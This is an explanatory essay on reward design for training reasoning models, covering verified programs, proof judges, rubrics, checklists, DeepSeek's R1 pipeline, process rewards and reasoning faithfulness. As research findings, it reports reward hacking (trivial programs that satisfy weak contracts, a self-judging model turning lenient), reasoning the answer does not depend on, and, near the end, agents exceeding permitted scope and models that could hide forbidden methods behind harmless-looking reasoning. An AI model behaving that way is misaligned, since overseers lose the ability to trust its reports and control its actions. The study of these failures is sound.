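In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs. A program earned 1 if it compiled and passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed to compile or altered the contract. The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that only compiled contributed to this average, so between 53% and 58% of programs passed verification at the peak.

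Tan then read the replies to five of the held-out problems. One contract, for a problem about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another contract included a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Both programs satisfied their contracts. Tan concludes that RLVR "moves reward design into the formal artifact". After Tan filtered a larger collection for contracts that matched their tasks and did not reveal too much of the solution, the average reward in a new run peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

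The 0.1 for compiling rewards an intermediate step. Every program that passes verification must first compile, so the credit favours no particular algorithm, but it can still favour a way of working. Suppose a safe template always compiles and never passes verification, while a serious attempt passes 8% of the time and otherwise fails to compile. The template averages 0.1 and the serious attempt 0.08. In the terms that Ng and his co-authors used for reward shaping, the credit is a bonus that the trainer never subtracts later. As with format rewards, GRPO magnifies its effect when none of the attempts at a problem passes verification.

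Tan saw the model drift towards templates that compile. In a later run, a larger model could make up to four attempts at each problem and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The reward now had more stages: −0.5 for changing the contract or switching off verification, −0.1 for a reply that a program could not read, 0 for code that did not compile, 0.1 for code that did, and between 0.42 and 1 for success, depending on how many attempts it took. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, and the share that passed verification from 1% or 2% to about 10%.

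### A trained judge for written proofs

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to mark such proofs and then used its marks as the reward for writing them. They could not rely on a model trained only on final answers, because such models often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

Each proof gets one of three marks: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a serious gap. A solution may not rely on a published result unless it also proves that result.

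The team gathered 17,503 problems from contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. The proof checker then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis and give a mark. If the experts' mark was s and the checker's was s′, it earned

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its reply followed the required layout. Giving full marks to a proof that deserved 0.5 therefore earned half the reward.

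This reward has the same weakness as one for final answers, because the checker could give a flawed proof the right mark but cite a flaw that doesn't exist. The team therefore trained a second model on experts' scores of the checker's analyses to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the mark. The team called this meta-verification and multiplied the checker's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the marks, though the second model also measured that quality.

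The proof writer had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment),

where the second score depends on how close the writer's own mark is to the checker's and on whether the flaws it reports are real. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case.

| Checker's mark for the proof | Writer's own mark | Highest reward |
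|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that finds a fatal error in its own proof and cannot repair it does better by admitting the error than by hiding it. The prompt also includes the marking scale and an instruction to find and fix problems until the model can make no further progress. R1-Zero's developers gave no such advice. Here people both asked for self-checking and rewarded it, although part of the 0.24 is a reward for a better product, since an honest account of a proof's gaps is also useful to the reader.

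As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the checker needed new examples. The team had the checker analyse each new proof several times and used meta-verification to confirm the flaws it reported. If enough analyses giving the lowest mark were confirmed, the proof received that mark. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof received a mark of 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

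For the hardest contests, the finished model kept a pool of proofs for each problem, starting with 64, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four and part of a fifth at the 2024 Chinese olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The mathematicians' marks are better evidence than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, which relied on marks from DeepSeek's own checker.

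The checker works without a reference solution, so a sound proof by an unusual route can earn full marks. This leaves more freedom of method than when DeepSeek-V3 judged R1's example solutions, because its prompt told it to look for agreement with the reference's reasoning. The checker still needs a standard for how much a proof may leave out. Lean's rules settle this for formal proofs, but here the mathematicians who marked the first proofs had to decide which omissions were minor. The proof-writing model learned to satisfy their standard of rigour as the checker had learned it.

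### Turning a rubric into a reward

Many tasks have neither a final answer nor a standard as settled as proof. In medicine, law or general advice, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a judge scores a reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the company Scale AI, give each line j of the rubric a weight w_j. A language model decides whether the reply meets the line, which makes c_j equal to 1 or 0, and the reward is

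r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Ordinary RLVR is then equivalent to using a rubric with one line, "the final answer is correct". Gunjal and colleagues give essential lines a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

As an invented example, suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The rubric might be:

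| Criterion | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises him not to take ibuprofen unless his doctor agrees | 1.0 | States a result |
| Explains that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding | 0.7 | States a result |
| Asks about his other medicines and his kidneys before suggesting another painkiller | 0.7 | Prescribes a step |
| Does not tell him to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | States a result |
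| Considers how the drugs interact before turning to the knee | 0.3 | Prescribes a step |

One reply meets all three lines that state a result but skips both steps. It earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.6 = 0.72. A second reply follows both steps, mentions the risk and leaves the warfarin alone, but then says that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine. It also earns (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3.6 = 0.72, because the credit for method makes up for the wrong advice.

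The labels in the last column are not always clear-cut. Asking about kidneys is a step, but a doctor who recommends a drug without asking has given poor care even if the patient comes to no harm. In advice, some steps are part of what people mean by a good result. The last line is different because the man gains nothing from the order in which the reply considers his problems.

In their guidelines, Gunjal and colleagues ask for rubrics that cover the "essential facts, reasoning steps, and conclusions" a correct answer needs. Language models wrote 7 to 20 rubric lines for each question, working from a reference answer. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

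| How the judge scored replies in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An overall mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| An overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In all three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, which worked better in the main experiments than adding up the weights. The researchers write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses marking against a reference, but a lead of 0.3 points does not support this. The rubrics helped most when they drew on a good answer. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. GPT-4o mini judged replies in those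 experiments during both training and the final test, so part of the gain may reflect what that judge tends to mark highly.

Rubrics can be used to grade the steps even when a task has a checkable answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps, which a reward for the final answer alone would not penalise.

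### Checklists of what the user asked for

A rubric contains less knowledge of method when its items come from the request itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), from the company Cohere, gives the example of a user who wants exactly three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A language model turns such a prompt into a checklist, a judge checks each item, and the reward is the share of items met.

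The user wanted all three, so partial credit rewards replies that failed. But when the trainer averages the scores for separate items, their errors partly cancel. Suppose a judge of the whole reply accepts 90% of good replies and 30% of failed ones, while a judge of single items is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. The table gives the average squared difference between each reward and the strict verdict, which is 1 for a reply that meets every requirement and 0 for any other.

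| Items met | Error with one overall verdict | Error with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The checklist is more accurate except on the near miss. Dash and colleagues prove a general version of this, and stress that a longer checklist cannot make up for a judge that keeps approving incomplete replies. With a separate judge, training on checklists raised scores by up to 11.1 points on IF-Eval, the test of explicit instructions on which R1-Zero did badly. That test is scored by fixed rules, so the gain does not depend on a model's judgment.

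The researchers also let the model in training act as its own judge. It can then raise its reward by writing better replies or by judging more leniently. Without safeguards, it judged more leniently, and its IF-Eval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps while its reward rose. To prevent this, they kept training the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalised it for approving everything.

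### How much a judge's errors matter

A judge's mistakes make the reward a less accurate measure of success, as a faulty checker's do, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found that many mistakes did little harm. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions, and varied only the judge. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models. The researchers also measured how often each training judge agreed with these three.

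A judge's agreement with the three expensive judges was a poor predictor of how well it worked for training. On HealthBench, the largest model reached 0.37 when trained with one judge and 0.46 with another that agreed less with the expensive three. With Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as the judge, it reached 0.45. Averaged over all the comparisons, training with Gemma 4 26B ended 1 point below training with the best judge tested, and its grading cost 98.8% less than that of the expensive models. An even cheaper judge ended 2.7 points below the best on average, but 6.2 points below on one of the medical tests, where it produced less than half of the possible improvement.

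GRPO may explain part of this tolerance because it compares replies to the same question, so a judge's error makes no difference if it adds the same amount to every reply. Plesner and colleagues note that their measure of agreement does not capture this, and they did not study which errors mattered.

Training with some judges made models worse. The weakest judge left the smallest model well below its score before training. An 8-billion-parameter model judged by a copy of its starting version also scored lower than before training, although that judge agreed fairly well with the three expensive judges. The study does not establish why.

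The study's design limits what its good results show. The researchers did not train a model with any of the three expensive judges, because the grading would have cost too much. The "best judge" in each comparison is therefore only the best of the imperfect judges they used, and a more accurate one might have done far better than all of them. The researchers also chose Gemma 4 26B based on its results in these same experiments, which inflates its average.

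A deeper problem is that language models did the final scoring. If the cheap and expensive judges share a bias, perhaps toward confident wording, training could raise the scores without improving the advice. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a judge that errs 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 13 chance of making no mistakes in 50 verdicts. All the judges also used the same rubrics, so the experiments concern errors in applying a rubric and would not reveal whether a rubric rewards the wrong things.

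### How much of the division survives

One way to test the division is to ask whether two equally good results, reached in different ways, earn the same reward.

| Task | What defines success | What favours a way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement and Lean's rules | AlphaProof's preference for short, balanced proofs |
| Verified program | The contract | Credit for code that compiles |
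| Written proof | Mathematicians' standard of rigour | Reward for self-assessment |
| Request with listed requirements | The request itself | Nothing, apart from the pull of partial credit |
| Open-ended advice | The rubric | Any line that prescribes a step |

Stating success and leaving the method to learning works best in formal proof, where a developer could drop the preference for short proofs and Lean would still accept every valid one. Every correct program compiles, so the developer could also drop the credit for compiling, though learning would start more slowly. Written proofs leave the method open, but their success depends on the judgement of people who have read many proofs. A checklist of a user's requirements needs no knowledge of method, provided that the list is complete.

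Open-ended advice is the hardest case because people who know what a good reply contains usually learned it in practice, as a way of approaching the problem. Someone writing a rubric can leave out the lines about order and style, but can't easily leave out the question about kidneys. Instead of using a rubric, Silver and Sutton would measure consequences, such as whether the man's knee improves and whether he bleeds. That would specify success without prescribing any step, but it would be slow, and GRPO would need the outcomes of 16 different replies to the same man, who can follow only one.

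## Supervising the reasoning again: from R1-Zero to R1

Most requests people make of a chatbot, like the question about warfarin, have no checkable answer, and R1-Zero's training had not rewarded it for handling them. R1-Zero also mixed languages and left its answers unexplained. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, and released it alongside R1-Zero. For R1, the developers chose a style of reasoning, prepared examples of it and directly rewarded one property of the reasoning text, all of which they had avoided with R1-Zero.

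### Rewritten examples and a reward for language

To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand worked examples. R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, and programs kept the attempts that had a correct answer and a readable layout. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. The developers preferred first-person reasoning that starts by making sense of the problem and then works through it in detail, with reflection and verification along the way. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I".

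According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers did this mainly for the product, because users find such reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They acknowledge that it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should, and write that the "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show human-like intelligence. This remark concerns R1's style, and R1-Zero had already learned to reconsider its work before anyone rewrote its reasoning.

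*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* examined 400 of R1's chains of reasoning, from four kinds of task, and found a regular sequence. R1 restates the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times, and then settles on a final one. This is close to the order DeepSeek preferred in its examples. Given a problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 of blue and half that much white, R1 wrote "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", worked out that the answer was 3, and then checked several times what "half that much" meant. The paper warns that human-like passages may come from data selection and fine-tuning, so they are poor evidence that R1 rediscovered human ways of thinking.

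After fine-tuning the base model on these examples, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning again, with one more reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

If the target language is English, a chain of 400 words with 300 in English earns 0.75. This rewards the process but doesn't measure whether any step is valid. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the reasoning mixed languages more and more during training when the reward was absent. Adding the reward kept the mixing under control, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer text they can read.

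The resulting model wrote most of the next set of examples, about 600,000 solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek kept only right answers and removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The developers wanted the reasoning to have short paragraphs and a conversational tone. Most importantly, they wanted the model to approach a request by first considering who the user is and what they need, including needs they have not stated. Annotators checked the results for accuracy.

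A last round of reinforcement learning combined R1-Zero's rules for checkable problems with two learned reward models for general requests. DeepSeek trained one to predict which of two replies is more helpful, using 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and the other on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model receives only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the reasoning, but the safety model receives the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that with longer use the reward kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems.

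### The scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested the intermediate models, which it calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, as well as the final one.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | Base model, then a few thousand rewritten examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 | 71.7% |
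| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 | 72.0% |
| Dev3 | Base model, then about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning with the reward models added | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 | 83.3% |

DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model, as the second column shows, so the fall from 77.9% to 59.0% on AIME in the first two rows does not mean that R1-Zero got worse when it was taught a human style. The base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples brought it most of the way to R1-Zero's score without any reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

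For Dev3, DeepSeek again started from the base model instead of continuing from Dev2, as *Thoughtology* also points out. What R1-Zero learned therefore reached R1 only through examples, first R1-Zero's own rewritten solutions and then solutions from Dev2, which had learned from the rewritten ones.

DeepSeek changed several things at once in most stages, so the table cannot show what caused each gain. Between Dev2 and Dev3, it changed the starting point, the number of examples and the mix of subjects. The score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of practical programming, rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek credits to additions that included new software engineering examples. The last stage added reward models and general requests, along with more practice on reasoning problems. DeepSeek calls the gains in coding and mathematics from that stage marginal, which fits most of its tests but not the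 283-point rise on Codeforces.

R1-Zero remained well ahead of R1 on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science questions, where it scored 75.8% against 71.5%. This fits DeepSeek's original worry that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model tries. The developers acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people currently know how to demonstrate. But R1-Zero also trained with a doubled length limit at the end, which Dev2 never had, and DeepSeek did not run the comparison that would separate the two explanations.

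R1 improved mostly in areas that R1-Zero's reward did not cover. Instruction following rose by 37 points in total, 25 of them at Dev1. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $82,000 for training R1 and $10,000 for creating the examples, together less than half of the $202,000 for R1-Zero. These figures exclude the annotators' work.

### Rewarding individual steps

DeepSeek's language reward applied to the reasoning as a whole. A process reward in the usual sense scores each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

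R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_t is the score for step t given the question and everything written so far. Such scores can show which step led to success or failure.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, is an early comparison of rewarding final answers with giving feedback on reasoning steps. Rewarding final answers was enough to get few of them wrong and needed less labelling, but feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues showed that supervising steps can improve mathematical reasoning. They also released PRM800K, a large collection of labels for the steps of mathematical solutions.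 A model trained on labels of this kind is called a process reward model.

Anyone who labels steps has to decide what makes a step good. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows a rule from earlier work in which annotators look for the first significant error, then count every step before it as correct and every later step as incorrect. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step has to be accurate, easy to verify, appropriate in its place and a reasonable direction to take, and it may correct an earlier mistake. The table applies both rules to an invented solution for the sum of the primes below 20.

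| Step | First-error rule | *VersaPRM*'s criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. | Correct | Good |
| The first four add up to 17. | Correct | Good |
| The last four add up to 50. | Incorrect | Bad |
| The total is 67. | Incorrect | Bad |
| Wait, 11 + 13 is 24 and 17 + 19 is 36, so the last four make 60. | Incorrect | Good |
| The total is 77. | Incorrect | Good |

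An outcome reward gives this solution full marks. Under the first-error rule, it scores no better than one that stopped at 67, so the rule gives no credit for the checking and correcting that R1-Zero learned. *VersaPRM*'s criteria do reward checking and correcting, but they also mark a correct step as bad if a reader would need extensive effort to verify it. Both rules define a good way of working, but their definitions conflict.

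Step labels don't have to include an opinion of this kind. Human labels are expensive, and *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how later teams produced step labels automatically. One approach is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed from the second step above but only 5 of 16 from the third, the third step probably contains a mistake. Each step's score comes from final answers, without anyone judging the step itself, so it adds almost no knowledge of method, though it depends on how well the model finishes solutions.

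DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up for three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and people cannot label enough of them.
- A learned scorer invites reward hacking and is costly to retrain, as the team also argued for R1-Zero.

The last of these is the most widely shared. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, so a model trained against one can exploit its errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also objects that a learned judge of steps brings back a weakness RLVR had removed. It proposes building solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each one. This avoids the learned judge,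 but someone must first divide the work into suitable operations, and that choice builds in a good deal of knowledge about method.

DeepSeek's developers say their failures with process reward models do not show that the approach is unworkable. They found these models good at picking the best of several finished answers, where no model is learning to exploit them. The company also returned to judging reasoning with a trained model when it worked on proofs.

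### One bit for a long attempt

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more basic objection to outcome rewards in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model may write for minutes to solve a problem, but its only feedback is a verdict on the answer, which reinforces its wrong turns along with its good steps. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. He said a person who had solved a hard problem would review which parts of the work went well.

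The arithmetic supports him. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable. When a model succeeds one time in ten, the average is 0.47 bits. The verdicts on R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. R1's supervised examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens), and each token shows the model what to write next.

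DeepSeek's results also show that a model can learn much more from imitating worked solutions than from being told whether its answers are correct. DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with outcome rewards, which Hu and colleagues compared with their own, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% after imitating solutions from the R1 project, without any reinforcement learning. On this evidence, a developer who already has a strong reasoning model should use its solutions to teach a weaker one.

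But teaching a smaller model this way requires a strong model first. The solutions that taught the smaller model came from a line of models that began with R1-Zero, which had learned from verdicts on its answers. People edited the style along the way but did not write the solutions. One bit per attempt was therefore enough to produce the material for much richer supervision, given millions of attempts and a base model that could already solve some of the problems. Such limited feedback can be enough if the verdicts mainly select among habits that the base model already has.

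Karpathy's objection is therefore a strong argument that the method is inefficient, but a weak one that it will fail. It also raises the concern that a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward with reasoning that did not help produce that answer.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper from April 2026. They used two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote beforehand. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer as before. Then

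CIR = (1/T) ∑ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T,

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that is 95% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, and stays 95% sure throughout, has a CIR of zero whatever it writes.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the question visible and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they differ. Reasoning can pass this test with some steps missing, so a low score is a clear sign of vagueness.

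The researchers applied RLVR to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and to Llama-3.2-3B, all of which could already follow instructions. The tasks were 40 kinds of puzzles and problems from the ReasoningGym collection. The main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On some tasks, such as applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results.

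This is probably because the model did not need to reason on those tasks. The researchers trained it again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it did as well without reasoning, and on average 5 points better. Where at least one measure had ended high, it scored 18 points higher when trained with reasoning. Where both measures were low, the model kept writing reasoning because the prompt asked for it, and the reward gave it no incentive to make that text useful.

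They then tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model, before RLVR, on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, 64 examples raised CIR at the end of training from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The examples showed the model a method for solving the tasks.

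The other remedy added CIR or SR to the reward, with the same weight as the right answer. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed at about the level of ordinary RLVR. Accuracy could have fallen, because a wrong answer with clear reasoning now earned as much as a right answer with vague reasoning. To check that the model was not raising SR simply by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also measured SR after removing any restatement of the question, and it still improved. The added rewards did not help on tasks where the model had almost never succeeded. They rewarded reasoning that a reader could follow and that the answer depended on, but gave no guidance on how to solve a puzzle.

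The researchers used small models and chose tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model already had some success, which favours tasks it can do without much reasoning. A model is less likely to solve a hard olympiad problem that way. R1-Zero improved by 62 points on AIME, and large gains went with better reasoning in this study, but the researchers did not test R1-Zero.

### When people care about the method

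Asking people only to define success assumes that they do not mind how a model achieves it. Sometimes they do not, as when someone just needs the sum of the primes below 20. But Uesato and colleagues give education as a field where people may want the reasoning itself, because a pupil learns little from a bare answer. DeepSeek's users wanted reasoning in one language. In such cases the reasoning is part of the product, so rewarding readable reasoning helps to specify success.

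Even if a method always gave the right result, many people would object if they could not read the reasoning or if the model had stolen the answer, but nobody would object merely because the solution did not begin by restating the problem. DeepSeek asked for reasoning that restated the problem partly because it expected better or more appealing replies, so its examples both specify what users want and advise the model on how to work.

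By this test, limits on the means an agent may use are also part of success. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, which forbid most ways of moving a piece but contain no advice on how to win. Similarly, a rule that an agent may use only the files and computers it has permission to use does not tell it how to do its task. People easily leave out such limits because they take them for granted. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer went beyond their permitted scope, in some cases into the systems of outside organisations.

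A checker that looks only at the result cannot enforce these limits. Grading the model's reasoning as well may not enforce them either, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning can learn to write such reasoning and keep using the forbidden method. For this reason, OpenAI says it keeps automated graders from seeing the reasoning during training, so that people can still use it to find out what a model is doing. R1-Zero's developers also left the reasoning ungraded, but they did so to see what the model would discover. DeepSeek's safety reward, by contrast, scores the reasoning along with the reply.
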